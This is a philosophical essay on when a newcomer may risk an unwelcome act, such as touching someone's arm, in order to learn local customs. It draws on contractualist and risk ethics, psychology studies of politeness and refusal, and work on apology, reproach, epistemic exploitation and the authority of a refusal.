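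Johann Frick's approach comes from contractualism, the theory associated with T. M. Scanlon that an act is wrong if it breaks principles nobody could reasonably reject. Frick assesses these principles by the prospects they give each person before anyone knows how things will turn out. Suppose the newcomer will try the touch on one of ten residents, chosen at random, with a 0.7 chance of welcome. For simplicity, suppose also that the whole value of the lesson goes to the other nine. The trial is worth 0.5 overall, so before she chooses, each resident can expect to gain 0.05 and has no reason to object.

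Now suppose everyone knows that she will choose this man. His prospects drop to −0.5, while the other nine can each expect about 0.11. He has a good objection, even though she might have done the same thing to him after drawing lots. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, criticises views like Frick's for giving moral weight to information about identity that should make no difference. I think it often should make a difference for a learner, because someone who knows in advance who will bear the risk can usually pick somebody else, or ask that person first.

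A more damaging problem arises when the chances really are equal. Each resident can then expect a tenth of the total, so each has reason to agree exactly when the total is positive, that is, at 0.6 or above. The theory was meant to stop an individual's objection from being outweighed by a sum, but here it gives the same answer as the sum. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as half of a dilemma. If contractualists look only at expected outcomes, it is unclear how they differ from cost-benefit analysts. If they let people object to what actually happens, the man who hated the touch has lost 4, and no one else has gained more than a fraction of 1. His objection would then be decisive, but the same reasoning would make most public policies wrong, since nearly all of them turn out badly for somebody.

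Frick's view also does little for the man when things go wrong. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it can't explain why the victims of an acceptable risk should be compensated. If his prospects were fair at the start, he apparently has no complaint left. Suikkanen proposes counting both the harm people suffer and the risks they have to live with, which at least takes the man's complaint into account.

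### The bread seller and the traveller

These theories are easiest to compare by looking at people for whom the risks don't even out. Take a woman who sells bread outside the station. She is the first person most newcomers talk to, and twenty of them a year try the arm touch on her.

At a 0.7 chance of welcome, each trial leaves her 0.5 worse off on average, or 10 over the year. But she is the same person every time, so the outcomes don't average out across newcomers. She gains 20 over the year if she likes the touch and loses 80 if she doesn't. After the first trial, the other nineteen newcomers are also finding out what somebody already knew.

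If we compare her with one newcomer at a time, as a court would, she has no complaint under reciprocity, because each exposes her to about as much awkwardness as she exposes them to. Her complaint is about the total awkwardness she is exposed to by all of them. Fletcher's principle of equal security supports that complaint, but comparing pairs misses it. Hansson's condition fits her case better. She may well profit from newcomers, who buy bread, but the arrangement isn't equitable, because the fishmonger across the square sells to them too and nobody touches him. Her objection is even clearer on Frick's view, since anyone could have predicted that she would bear most of the risk.

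The traveller leaves on Thursday and won't be back, so she will never be the resident on whom a later arrival practises. The formula partly accounts for this, because a lesson she can use for only three days is worth less. If v falls from 1 to 0.2, the threshold that counts everyone rises from 0.6 to 0.76, close to the man's own 0.8. On Fletcher's view she takes without giving, much as New Zealand does when it hires doctors who practised on patients elsewhere. She could reply that she puts up with tourists at home, but that helps only if the man travels too.

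I would not rely too heavily on reciprocity, though. Someone with a brain injury may misread people all his life and impose more awkwardness than he ever receives. If reciprocity were the only justification, he would always be in his neighbours' debt for trying to live among them. Frick's view is kinder to him, because any of his neighbours could suffer the same injury tomorrow, so each has reason to want people in the town to be patient with those who have it. The traveller has no such claim on the man's patience, because she could shake hands until Thursday.

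### What a learner may risk

The theories disagree about foundations, but they support much the same limits on trials. A learner should begin with something small that the other person can stop. Suppose the newcomer only holds her hand out partway. That might be worth half as much to the man as the touch and only a quarter as bad if he dislikes it, so b = 0.5 and h = 1. His own threshold falls from 0.8 to about 0.67. At a 0.7 chance of welcome, he now comes out slightly ahead on average, and no one has to accept an expected loss for someone else's benefit. Choosing a smaller act can often avoid the moral problem, so she doesn't need a theory to excuse it.

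Apprentices learn in this order too. As Gray describes it, they start with small tasks and limited responsibility, and a trainee puts in a first central line, a tube into a large vein, under close supervision. The newcomer has to supervise herself, so she has reason to take smaller steps than a trainee would. Some acts, such as publishing a neighbour's secret, can't be tried on a small scale first. A learner who doesn't know whether the other person would mind has to ask or leave it alone.

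She should also avoid practising mainly on people who can't easily object. According to Gray, Gawande got surgical experience on poor patients who had no other choice. The bread seller can't leave her stall, and a waitress may not want to annoy a customer. An unwelcome act is often worse for such people because they can do less to end it, even though they seem easy to practise on because they make so little fuss. Concentrating the practice on them is unfair because they didn't choose it. The volunteers who let Otago's medical students learn genital examinations on them take on far more than their share, but nobody is imposing on them, because they have agreed to it.

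Finally, she shouldn't run a trial if she could get the answer with less burden on others. In the formula, v covers only what she couldn't have learned by watching or asking. If she could have learned everything that way, v is zero and the threshold goes back up to 0.8. Chiong wants trainees to use rubber models and simulations before they touch a patient, and *See one, do one, teach one*, an account of training in a trauma department, says that students should attempt a procedure only after watching it several times and hearing a clear explanation. Earlier newcomers are the people most likely to have the answer already. If the first had told the other nineteen that the bread seller hates having her arm touched, they would have had no excuse for touching it.

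## What people's reactions do and do not tell the learner

The newcomer's case for trying the touch depends partly on v, the value of what she learns. If everyone in town would smile at her whatever they felt, she would learn nothing from their smiles and v would be zero. So she needs to know how much she can tell about people's feelings from their reactions. Psychologists have studied this mainly with conversations and romantic advances, which differ from a touch on the arm but present the same difficulty of judging what someone feels from how they react.

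### A week of talking to strangers

People who approach strangers tend to expect a worse reaction than they get. Sandstrom, Boothby and Cooney (2022), in *Talking to strangers*, had students play a scavenger-hunt game on their phones for a week. Manis (2022), in *Psychology researchers find that a simple “talking to strangers” intervention*, reports that there were 286 students, from one American and one British university. Each day the students chose at least one mission, such as finding someone in a hat or someone drinking coffee. One group had to chat with the person for a few minutes, while the control group only had to observe.

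*Talking to Strangers*, a newspaper column about the study (Skenazy, 2022), reports that only 40% of the talkers initially expected the first person they approached to talk to them. The researchers report in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that 87% of the talkers' 1,336 conversations were with the first person they approached. The talkers worried less about rejection each day, and a week after the game ended they were still less worried than at the beginning. The researchers say that the observers' attitudes didn't change, and although Manis mentions some improvement among them, the students still learned more by trying than by watching.

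The 87% figure covers only conversations that took place, so it leaves out any student who was refused and gave up. The students also chose whom to approach and probably avoided people who looked busy or cross.

Other studies have similar findings and similar gaps. *Why do people avoid talking to strangers?* (Sandstrom and Boothby, 2020) pooled seven studies with 2,304 participants and found that conversations went much better than people had feared. But in the largest study, only 117 of the 1,521 people who made predictions went on to talk to a stranger and report back. In Schroeder, Lyons and Epley's *Hello, stranger?*, London-area train commuters asked to talk to a fellow passenger had a more pleasant journey than those asked to sit alone or do as usual, but only 78% of those asked to talk did so. A second experiment suggested that commuters avoid trying because they think others won't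 be interested.

What people learn this way may not last. *Fleeting Generalization* (Atir and Epley, 2026) reports three experiments in which one conversation made people more optimistic about the next. Within a week or two, though, they were about as pessimistic as people who had not had the conversation, partly because they remembered it as less pleasant than it had felt. The week of daily practice may have worked better because of the repetition, but Sandstrom and colleagues followed the students for only one more week. If the newcomer forgets her lessons that fast, the formula overstates their value.

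These figures come from the people who did the approaching, which is their main limitation for the newcomer. A stranger who agrees to talk may not welcome the conversation. In an interview with Nesi in *How to talk to strangers*, Sandstrom says the other person is "generally polite, even when they don't want to talk". That is reassuring for someone afraid of a snub, but it makes a friendly reply harder to interpret.

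It also proves little if the stranger keeps talking, because they may have wanted to leave several minutes earlier. Sandstrom (2023), in *Nervous about talking to strangers?*, notes that conversations almost never end when both people want them to, and that people at workshops on talking to strangers struggle to think of ways to leave without lying or pretending to need the toilet.

Some better evidence suggests that the welcome is real. Studies that ask both people find that conversation partners generally like us more than we think. About 40% of the talkers also said they had exchanged contact details and followed up with at least one person they met. A stranger who answers a message days later is probably not just being polite. But each talker could have met several people that week, so the figure doesn't show how the others felt.

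### Why a refusal is hard to give

Vanessa Bohns and Lauren DeVincent surveyed 942 graduate students, as Bohns recounts for SPSP. Of these, 277 had either romantically pursued someone in their field who wasn't interested or been pursued by someone they weren't interested in. The suitors thought the people they pursued had felt freer and more comfortable saying no than the students who had been pursued reported feeling.

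The suitors and targets in the first study may have been remembering different kinds of encounters, so Bohns and DeVincent ran a second. They had 385 people read a story about someone asking a co-worker on a date, and randomly assigned each to imagine being the suitor or the target. Again the suitors underestimated how uncomfortable it would be to refuse. In Harvard Business Review's *To Reduce Sexual Misconduct*, they call this a "cognitive blind spot". Female suitors had it as much as male suitors, although women were far more often the targets.

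Nobody in the second study had to refuse anyone, and people are bad at imagining what refusing is like. Joel, Teper and MacDonald (2014), in *People Overestimate Their Willingness to Reject Potential Romantic Partners*, showed single students three dating profiles and let them pick a favourite. They then made the chosen person less appealing. In the first experiment, 132 students saw an unattractive photograph of the person. In the second, 99 students learned that the person had three traits they had earlier named as reasons never to date someone. Some students were told that this person was in the building and wanted to meet them, and the others were asked to imagine it.

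| What was wrong with the date | Agreed to exchange details, imagined date | Agreed, date they believed was real |
|---|---|---|
| Unattractive photograph | 16% | 37% |
| Three "deal-breaker" traits | 46% | 74% |

In the first experiment, 63% of the students who thought the person was real rejected them, compared with 84% of those who only imagined the situation. In the second, the figures were 26% and 54%. Students who thought the person was real were more concerned about hurting the person's feelings than the other students had imagined being. This concern explained part of the difference, though the statistical support for that explanation was weaker in the second experiment. In the first experiment, students who thought the date was real also reported more genuine interest, so not every yes was reluctant. But many of them agreed at least partly out of kindness, and the person they agreed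 to meet could not have told which ones. If imagining a refusal makes it seem easier than it is, the targets in Bohns and DeVincent's second study may have understated their discomfort.

People who do refuse often soften their refusal. In *Although Her Words Said No, Her Actions Spoke Otherwise*, a 2025 study, potential jurors read about sexual encounters in which a woman refused a man in the ways people ordinarily decline things. One woman explained why she couldn't have sex instead of saying she didn't want to, and a participant supposed the man thought her reason no longer applied because she had since slept and sobered up. Another participant took a second woman's gentle refusal as "not yet". Similarly, if the man on the street says he has a sore shoulder, the newcomer may conclude she should try the other arm.

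### How the two findings fit together

The studies of strangers and of suitors measure different things, so their findings are compatible even though they can seem to support opposite advice about whether to be bolder or hold back. The researchers who studied strangers counted how often people go along with an approach. Bohns and DeVincent asked only about unwanted advances, so their results can't show how common those are, but they do show that people who mind find it harder to say so than suitors think. A person can underestimate how many people would welcome a chat while also overestimating how easily the rest could refuse.

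The acts differ too. Answering a question about the weather is less of an imposition than going on a date, and a touch on the arm is somewhere in between. Bohns thinks many people, men especially, should make more sure of the other person's interest before asking them out, but doesn't conclude that they need to be certain.

A week of pleasant exchanges will probably reduce the newcomer's exaggerated fear of rejection. It may also strengthen her mistaken belief that anyone who minded would have told her, even though a polite stranger who minded would have seemed just as pleasant.

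### What a polite reaction is worth

Suppose 80 of every 100 people in the man's position would welcome the touch and 20 would mind. Everyone who welcomes it reacts politely, and so do half of those who mind. The newcomer would get 90 polite reactions, 80 of them from people who welcomed the touch. If the man reacts politely, the chance that he welcomed it is therefore 80/90, or about 0.89. She already thought it was 0.8 before she touched him, so his polite reaction is only weak evidence that he welcomed it.

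If p is the chance of welcome beforehand and q is the share of those who mind but stay polite, the chance of welcome after a polite reaction is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

| Share of those who mind who stay polite | Chance of welcome, starting from 0.8 | Chance of welcome, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Nine in ten | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| All | 0.80 | 0.50 |

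The suitors in Bohns and DeVincent's study would tend to underestimate q, the chance that someone who dislikes what the newcomer does will hide it. If the newcomer thinks nobody would hide their dislike, she will take every smile as proof that the person doesn't mind.

The same arithmetic applies to the week of conversations. Suppose that 13% of the strangers refused to talk, and that half of those who would rather have been left alone chatted anyway. Then 26% would rather have been left alone, twice the refusal rate. Nobody knows the real proportion, but if anyone chatted only out of politeness, counting refusals underestimates how many people would rather have been left alone.

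She learns more from an awkward reaction than from a smile, though it can mislead her too. Sandstrom warns that people often need a moment to realise that a stranger is just being friendly. Suppose 8 of the 80 people who welcome the touch look startled, as do the 10 who mind and show it. The chance that a startled man welcomed the touch is then 8 in 18, or 0.44. His reaction lowers her estimate by 0.36, whereas a smile would have raised it by less than 0.1. A learner who dismisses startled looks as shyness and counts smiles as approval is therefore ignoring her best evidence.

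She can't easily solve this by touching his arm again, because his politeness is probably a habit. If the same half of those who mind always hide it, the chance that he welcomes the touch stays at 0.89 however many times he reacts politely. If he instead decided afresh each time whether to hide his dislike, a second polite reaction would raise that chance to 0.94.

### People who can't afford to object

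The bread seller has a stall to run and the waitress needs her tips, so both have more reason than the man to hide their dislike. If nine in ten of those who mind would stay polite, a smile from either woman or seller raises the chance that the learner is welcome only from 0.8 to 0.82. Practising on such people is unfair and teaches the learner very little, which removes much of the benefit that might have justified the imposition.

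Medicine provides a much more serious example. *Shroud waving self-determination*, an interview study of childbirth in the Netherlands, quotes a midwife who finds it "incredibly easy" to announce a vaginal examination, after which women "almost always say yes". Many of the mothers interviewed had agreed because they didn't know they could refuse. One said that patients have to give permission for everything, but that "yes" is the only correct answer. She may have had good reason to think so, since staff overrule at least half of refusals of such examinations, according to earlier figures cited in the study. Patients have little reason to refuse if staff overrule them, and a midwife who judged by their answers would conclude that hardly anyone minds.

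A new manager who pats people's shoulders may get smiles for years from staff who dislike it, because they report to her. She might learn more from how colleagues of her own rank react, or from one employee who has already resigned.

### Misreading that runs both ways

A recipient who doesn't hide his reaction may still show it in a way that the learner can't read. Researchers used to attribute trouble between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. Damian Milton, an autistic scholar, proposed instead that each side misreads the other, and named this the double empathy problem. *The social self*, a 2026 review, quotes Milton's definition of it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors". According to a later restatement, it can happen between any two people but is more likely when their dispositions are very different.

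Even the usual signs of a good conversation may mislead. When two non-autistic people talk, they get on better if they look at each other and show they are listening, such as by nodding. In autistic pairs, less of this went with better rapport, according to *Communication in Autistic Adults*, a 2025 review. If the man looks past the newcomer and doesn't nod, she may think he disliked the touch when he is comfortable. If she is autistic and he isn't, he may respond coolly because her manner puzzles him, and she may wrongly blame the touch.

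The evidence that autistic and non-autistic people misread each other is mixed. In a 2020 study of 72 people, each person in a chain retold a story to the next. Chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people lost details fastest, and the people in them reported less rapport. *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025) reports a repeat of the test with 311 people at three sites, in which the mixed chains did no worse than the others. Non-autistic chains had the highest rapport, and participants got on better when the researchers had told them who was autistic.

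The larger study is better evidence about retelling stories, but someone can follow a story and still miss that the person telling it is uncomfortable. More direct tests also leave room for doubt. In *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023), 102 non-autistic students watched recorded conversations and tended to rate the non-autistic speakers and their conversations most favourably. This could reflect prejudice as much as any difference in the conversations. According to *Do you feel me?*, one study found that non-autistic people were worse at recognising emotions in photographs of autistic faces than of non-autistic ones. But autistic observers did equally badly with the autistic faces, and they should have done better if the difficulty came only from a mismatch between observer and face.

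Milton's idea can be useful to a learner even if it doesn't explain every difficulty between autistic and non-autistic people. When an exchange goes badly, she shouldn't assume that the other person is the one who misunderstood. She should also value directness, because she learns more if the man says "I don't like that" than she would from twenty smiles. Crompton and colleagues note that autistic people often speak more frankly, and that others sometimes hear this as rudeness.

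### How to get a reaction worth having

The learner needs the information, so she has a duty to make it easy to give, above all by making it easy to refuse. Telling people that they may refuse is not enough. *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer* (Schlund, Sommers and Bohns, 2024) cites research showing that this reminder tends to make people comply more. People mostly know that they are allowed to say no, but they don't know how to do it without giving offence.

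Schlund and colleagues tested a remedy by having an experimenter ask students to unlock their phones and hand them over, so that she could take them out of the room and "check for some things". She told some students that they could refuse, and told others that if they wanted to refuse they should say "I'd rather not". In the first experiment, with 174 students, those given the phrase rated their freedom to say no at 4.71 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 for those told only that they could refuse. In the second, with 323 participants and slightly longer scripts, the ratings were 4.83 and 4.51.

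Most of them handed over their phones anyway. In the first experiment, 70% did so with the words and 80% without. In the second, the rates were 78% and 83%. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance. So the newcomer can make the man feel somewhat freer by giving him a way to decline, but she still can't assume he means his yes. She might do better to offer an alternative. If she asks whether people here shake hands or touch arms when they meet, he can choose the handshake without turning her down.

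People can also show what they want before anyone approaches them. *The Nudge Effect of “Happy to Chat” Badges* examines one such scheme in England. When a London commuter handed out badges reading "Tube chat?" in 2016, other passengers made their own, including one that said "Don't even think about talking to me". Either badge spares its wearer a face-to-face refusal. But a learner can't tell from the absence of a badge whether someone wants to talk.

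The learner shouldn't treat silence as approval. One of the potential jurors thought that "the absence of words or actions indicates consent". That rule is convenient for the person acting but bad for anyone who freezes or doesn't want a scene. The learner can reverse it by going further only if the other person does something to invite it. For example, she can hold her hand out partway and wait.

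Sandstrom once asked a woman on the London Underground how her day was going, got a noncommittal answer, and thought the conversation might be over. After a pause, the woman asked the same question back, and soon confided that she had just found out she was pregnant. Sandstrom advises people to be patient after a lukewarm start and to respect a refusal. Pausing is a good way to do both because it lets the other person decide whether to continue. Someone who filled the pause with more questions would not have found out whether the woman wanted to talk.

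The learner should look for reactions from people who are free to give honest ones, such as friends, other newcomers, people of equal standing, and anyone who can easily walk away. If she asks the man face to face whether he minded, he will again find it easiest to be polite. He might be franker with the colleague who introduced them, or in a written reply, since Schlund and colleagues cite research suggesting that people respond more freely to requests by email. She can't insist on an answer, but she can notice how he greets her next time. She should stop if he has started to keep his shopping bag between them, but if he reaches for her arm himself, that is much better evidence than his first smile that he doesn't mind.

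## What is owed after an unwelcome act

Suppose the newcomer watched greetings for a week, asked two residents about them, touched the man's arm lightly, and felt him flinch. She took reasonable care, so it would be harsh to blame her. But the touch was still unwelcome, and she may owe him something for it. He may also owe her at least a hint about what went wrong.

### Who should bear an honest mistake

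Bolinger divides mistakes about consent by their cause. A learner makes a "reasonable" error when the recipient gave a public signal of consent without meaning to. If a man held out his elbow from habit and she took it, he is partly responsible for the touch and can't expect her to make up for it. A learner makes a merely "rational" error when she had good evidence of consent but the recipient gave no such signal. If she relied on his sister's word, she may be blameless and still owe him compensation, like a doctor misinformed by a nurse.

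The newcomer should make up for her mistake, even though she did nothing foolish and this can seem unfair. If only people at fault had to make up for their mistakes, the person whose rights were violated would bear the whole burden of every innocent one. Bolinger compares the learner to someone who makes a sensible bet, loses, and still has to pay. The newcomer's position is arguably worse than a gambler's, because she risked the man's comfort and not her own. Bolinger adds that the case for compensation is stronger when only the person who made the mistake benefits from it. It is also stronger when the same people keep suffering such mistakes, as the bread seller does. Without compensation, she is less secure than her neighbours simply because others are more inclined to intrude on her.

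Usually the newcomer only needs to correct the man's impression that she feels free to touch him. A few words will do that, and nobody pays compensation for making someone flinch. If she knocked coffee onto his sleeve, she should offer to have it cleaned, and if she jarred an injured shoulder, she could carry his shopping.

She may have reason to say them even if he was willing. Renzo describes a father who sees on a security camera that his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father silently consents, so that his son won't be a thief. Renzo calls this consent defective, because the son isn't responding to it. It removes the father's claim against his son but leaves a "moral remainder", which might be a duty to apologise, compensate or explain. The son might owe an apology just for being willing to steal, but Renzo replies that he would still have something to explain even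 if he needed the money to prevent some moral tragedy, and so wasn't culpable.

The idea of a remainder fits a learner who gets lucky. If the man had privately decided that the newcomer was welcome to touch his arm, and she touched it without looking for any sign of that, she would owe him nothing he could demand, but an explanation would be decent. The idea doesn't fit the case of a man who never consented, because he has an actual claim. She usually can't tell which of these men she has touched, but she should say something to either, so she doesn't have to find out before speaking.

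Renzo thinks that forgiveness, too, can leave the wrongdoer with something still to do. Someone who forgives before hearing an apology gives up any claim to one, but the wrongdoer still ought to acknowledge the wrong. So if the man says "forget it" before the newcomer speaks, he may have waived compensation, but she still has reason to say sorry. She should keep it short, since he has just asked to drop the subject.

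### How people repair small offences

In *Relations in Public* (1971), the sociologist Erving Goffman uses the term "remedial work" for what people do to steer others away from the worst reading of an act. If you tread on a stranger's foot, for example, he could take it as clumsiness or as contempt. Goffman describes three kinds of remedial work. An account explains the act so that it looks less bad, as when you say that you didn't see his foot. In an apology, you split yourself into the part that broke the rule and the part now speaking, which sides with the rule. A request asks someone to allow what would otherwise be an offence, so it normally comes beforehand, as when you ask to squeeze past.

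An apology calls for an answer. You say sorry and the stranger says it's all right. If you are being especially polite, you thank him and he says it was nothing. Until he answers your apology, you don't know whether the matter is closed.

The newcomer might explain that she is new and that people touch arms where she comes from. This helps because the man may have thought she was flirting, or claiming a closeness they don't have. With only this account, he has reason to think better of her but doesn't know whether she will do it again. She can tell him that by apologizing. In Goffman's full version of an apology, the offender shows embarrassment, makes clear that she knows what was expected, condemns what she did and the self that did it, promises to behave properly, and offers some penance or restitution. Doing all this over a touch on the arm would impose on him more than the touch did,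 so "Sorry, I'll shake hands next time" is enough.

She should ask the next time they meet, when she can hold out a hand and wait. If she asks "You don't mind, do you?" just after touching him, he can no longer refuse, even though it sounds like a request, and can only excuse her or make a scene.

An apology can go wrong in a similar way. People expect an apology to get an answer, so even a good one puts some pressure on the man to say that it's fine. The newcomer can keep that pressure low by saying that she's sorry and won't do it again, then asking whether the market opens on Sundays, so that he can reply about the market. If she tells him that she feels dreadful and that he must think she's awful, he has to comfort her or seem cruel. That may well be a larger imposition than the original act. A fair test is whether her apology would still work if he said nothing. It would if it showed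 him that she had understood her mistake and what she would do differently, but not if she needed him to reassure her.

If she does none of this, she may soon become blameworthy despite her excuse. In *Blame in the Aftermath of Excused Wrongdoing*, Piovarchy (2020) argues that people with a good excuse can still acquire duties to improve themselves, to make reparations and to retract the meaning their act expressed. If they fail to do so, they show a lack of regard for the victim, and others may fairly blame them for it. The newcomer could be blameless for touching the man's arm but blameworthy if she then sees him flinch and laughs.

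### Reproaching someone who could not have known

Besides flinching, the man might tell her sharply that people here keep their hands to themselves. Calhoun (1989), in *Responsibility and reproach*, argues that it is sometimes reasonable to reproach someone who couldn't have known better, even though it seems unjust.

Calhoun writes about sexist practices that most people accept as normal. A man who addresses women by unprofessional labels, as everyone around him does, may have no way of seeing that it's wrong, and Calhoun doesn't consider him blameworthy. Calhoun calls this kind of setting an abnormal moral context. Norlock, reviewing *Moral Aims*, a collection of Calhoun's essays, says that in a normal context people share a moral language and agree on most of the rules, even if they argue about particular cases.

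In a normal context we can safely excuse people, because everyone still knows that the act was wrong. Question Journal's *Should we blame wrongdoers who are merely conforming to widespread social practices?* (2019) explains that in an abnormal context, an excuse seems to endorse the act and makes the practice look unchangeable. Reproach spreads knowledge of the standard, motivates people to rise above their conditioning, and treats them as able to govern their own conduct.

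The objection is that this uses a blameless person to teach others. Erin Kelly's *What is an excuse* (2018) helps to show why that is unfair. To call an act wrong is to say that one couldn't justify it to the people it harms, which may be true even if the person who did it bore them no ill will. Excuses concern fairness instead. So the man may be right that the newcomer wronged him and still treat her unfairly if he scolds her as though she had known. Bolinger quotes the legal scholar Aya Gruber, who has a similar worry about punishing a few people at random in the hope of changing everyone else. Bolinger replies that apology and compensation are enough, and that nobody is proposing to make honest mistakes a crime.

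In *Relating Responsibly*, a prize-winning student essay, Krawec (2014) reports Calhoun's view that in an abnormal context reproach can be justified or can have a point, but not both. People who couldn't have known better may learn from reproach they don't deserve, but it has little to teach those who knew and therefore deserve it. Calhoun mostly favours reproach that has a point, even when it isn't justified, because people won't recognise a moral requirement as binding if nobody ever faces reproach for breaking it. Krawec thinks this is a false dilemma, since people can examine and revise the attitudes they grew up with, and are at fault if they don't. That may be fair to a man who has had decades to notice how women react to him, but it isn't fair to someone who arrived last week.

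Calhoun's argument also doesn't fit the newcomer well if everyone else in town knows that people don't touch arms, because excusing her won't make anyone think that they do. A friendly word will give her the information she needs. But suppose most residents do touch arms, and the man belongs to a minority who hate it and rarely say so. If he tells her "don't worry, everyone does it", he confirms a custom he would like to end. On Calhoun's argument, he then has a good reason to speak up, even though the newcomer is only copying her neighbours.

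Teaching a newcomer a norm justifies only as much reproach as she needs to learn it. Miranda Fricker argues in *What's the Point of Blame* (2017) that the basic purpose of blame is to bring the wrongdoer's moral understanding closer to the blamer's. If the newcomer pulls her hand back and says sorry, she and the man who objected already agree, and he has little left to achieve by blaming her. If she says that he's being oversensitive, he has more reason to be blunt. Shouting at her across the market square would embarrass her much more than saying "please don't do that", and it would teach her nothing extra.

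### Who has to do the teaching

If reproach is valuable because it teaches, people may come to expect it from those they have wronged. Question Journal warns that excusing everyone who doesn't know better leaves the few who do with the enormous task of educating the rest. Berenstain (2016) argues in *Epistemic Exploitation* that expecting this education is itself a wrong. Epistemic exploitation occurs when privileged people compel marginalised people to educate them about the oppression they face.

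In one of Berenstain's examples, Amina, a Black woman, is out with Ben, a white acquaintance, when a white woman touches her hair and exclaims how soft it is. Amina tells her not to. The woman says she was just trying to compliment her and leaves angrily, and Ben asks Amina why she was so rude. Amina is tired and doesn't feel like explaining the history of white people treating Black women's bodies as objects. But if she says she doesn't want to talk about it, Ben may see her as an angry Black woman. In Goffman's terms, the woman who touched her offered an account but no apology, and Ben now expects Amina to do the repair work.

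The explanation would be unpaid work, and it would take time from whatever else Amina wanted to do with her evening. Berenstain thinks it would be exploitative even if Ben listened well and changed his ways, because he would benefit while she bore the burden. Often the listener responds with doubt instead, and if he presents his own confusion as a serious objection, she has to answer it or look as though she has lost the argument. The newcomer would do this to the man on a small scale if she responded to his flinch with "but everybody here does it".

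Most awkward greetings aren't epistemic exploitation. The man may be no more marginalised than she is, and if she is a refugee, strangers are more likely to ask her to account for herself than to ask him. Berenstain's objection still applies to any recipient who would suffer for declining to explain.

Neal (2018), in *Epistemic Entrapment*, agrees that Berenstain has identified ways of asking that people should avoid, but argues that the account creates further barriers. This objection has some merit, since a learner who thinks every question is exploitative will stop asking and go back to guessing. But Berenstain accepts that marginalised people may choose to answer questions, and may even offer themselves as a general resource, as long as they don't do so out of fear of what happens if they refuse. So the learner can ask if the other person has what Neal's subtitle calls a right of exit.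 That right sometimes offers little protection, because people can refuse only by giving up their say in something that will affect them. An essay on the philosophy blog Philosophie InDebate discusses institutions that call on trans groups to help with projects that will affect those groups and will go ahead whether they help or not.

How much a recipient owes a learner depends on how difficult or risky it would be for him to respond and on his own part in the mistake. If she has taken care and seems likely to repeat the act, he probably owes her a signal that it was unwelcome, provided he can give one safely. Stepping back or saying "I'd rather not" takes a second and spares them both another mistake. He has more reason to respond if he seemed to invite the act, for example by holding out his elbow, because she will keep relying on that invitation until he shows her otherwise.

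A signal from the man is enough because the newcomer doesn't need his reasons to stop. *Why You Ought to Defer* (Pearlman and Williams, 2022) distinguishes trusting what someone tells you from acting in accordance with it. The newcomer may suspect that the man is just in a bad mood and still keep her hands off his arm, so he doesn't have to mention his religion or his shoulder to persuade her.

He owes her an explanation if he wants more than for her to stop. If he complains to her employer, or tells their mutual colleague to drop her, she is entitled to know what she is supposed to have done. He also owes her one if he misled her, say by telling her that everyone here loves a hug. A host who invited her or a manager responsible for training her has taken on the job of explaining, and can't fairly leave her to guess. It matters that the manager is paid to explain, because part of Berenstain's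 complaint is that this work is usually unpaid.

Sometimes the person who was touched owes the learner nothing, not even a frown. A waitress doesn't have to risk her tips to improve a customer's manners. Nobody has to repeat a signal that was ignored, or teach someone who could have learned the rule by looking around. Someone who has suffered a serious wrong, such as groping, has no duty to help the offender understand it. The learner can't complain in any of these cases that no one told her. She can instead ask someone who didn't have to put up with the touch, such as another newcomer or the colleague who introduced the two of them, and who may be glad to talk about it.

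### Carrying the lesson over

The newcomer has learned something from an act that was unwelcome to the man. If she forgets it, someone else will have to put up with the same mistake, and she can no longer plead ignorance. She also has to work out how widely the lesson applies.

The lesson from the man's clear dislike applies almost fully to him, so she shouldn't touch his arm again unless he invites it. It applies only partly to other residents. As a rough example, suppose she had been 95% sure that nine in ten people in town welcome the touch, and thought there was a 5% chance that only one in ten do. The next resident would then have had a 0.86 chance of welcoming it. The man's dislike is nine times as likely if only one in ten welcome the touch, so she should now be only about 68% sure that nine in ten do, and the next resident's chance falls to about 0.64. The next resident would still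 be more likely than not to welcome the touch, but 0.64 is well below the 0.8 that the earlier example required when only the recipient's interests count, so she should go back to watching and asking.

If she puts his reaction down to one man's sensitivity, she ignores good evidence about everyone else, but one flinch is too little evidence to conclude that people here are cold, and that conclusion would insult the town. How much she can infer about others depends on why he flinched. If he had a sore shoulder, she learns almost nothing about his neighbours, but if he was following a rule of his religion, she has some evidence about others who share it, though not that they all keep the rule. She shouldn't ask the next member of his congregation to explain what they all think. Berenstain cites the philosopher Emmalon Davis, who argues that treating people as spokespersons for their group wrongs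 them even when it gives them extra credit as experts, and that it often leaves them with the burden of educating others.

She may also have misjudged how well she reads people. If she was sure he was leaning towards her when he was turning to go, she should trust her impressions less for a while, including her impression that other people were happy with the touch.

When the next newcomer asks her about greetings, she can mention that some people here dislike being touched, without saying who or why.

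## When to stop trying

The newcomer learned something from the man's flinch about what he, and perhaps his neighbours, would like. If he had said "please don't do that", she would have learned much the same, but he would also have ended any permission she had to touch his arm. Someone who refuses gives evidence about what they welcome and also exercises authority over what others may do to them.

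A request to stop overrides earlier evidence that the person welcomes the behavior. Suppose a woman has touched a man's arm on nine mornings and he has seemed pleased each time, but on the tenth he asks her not to. She has to stop, even though nine good reactions and one bad one are still decent evidence that he usually enjoys the touch.

The philosopher Mason explains in *Sexual Refusal* that someone with authority over something has the right to decide it and thereby give other people obligations, and "because I said so" is reason enough. A parent can tell a babysitter that the children are going to camp, and the babysitter has to accept the decision even if she has better arguments. Two parents have to persuade each other, because neither has more authority. Each of us has this kind of authority over our own body, so the man's refusal gives the newcomer a duty to stop whether or not the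 man's reasons are good.

### Why a refusal now defeats an earlier yes

People can usually take back their consent, but they can't take back a promise. In *Fickle consent*, Dougherty (2013) asks why. In one example, Alfred has asked a friend to pierce his ear, but on the day he loses his nerve and says he has changed his mind. The friend knows that Alfred always gets cold feet and later regrets backing out, so the friend has good evidence that Alfred will later say the piercing would have been fine. It would still be wrong to go ahead. Dougherty's principle, PRESENT DISSENT, is that outside binding contracts, a person's refusal now defeats their earlier consent, as long as they are in a suitable state of mind. Other moral considerations can still outweigh the refusal, as when someone crosses another person's lawn to escape a violent mob.

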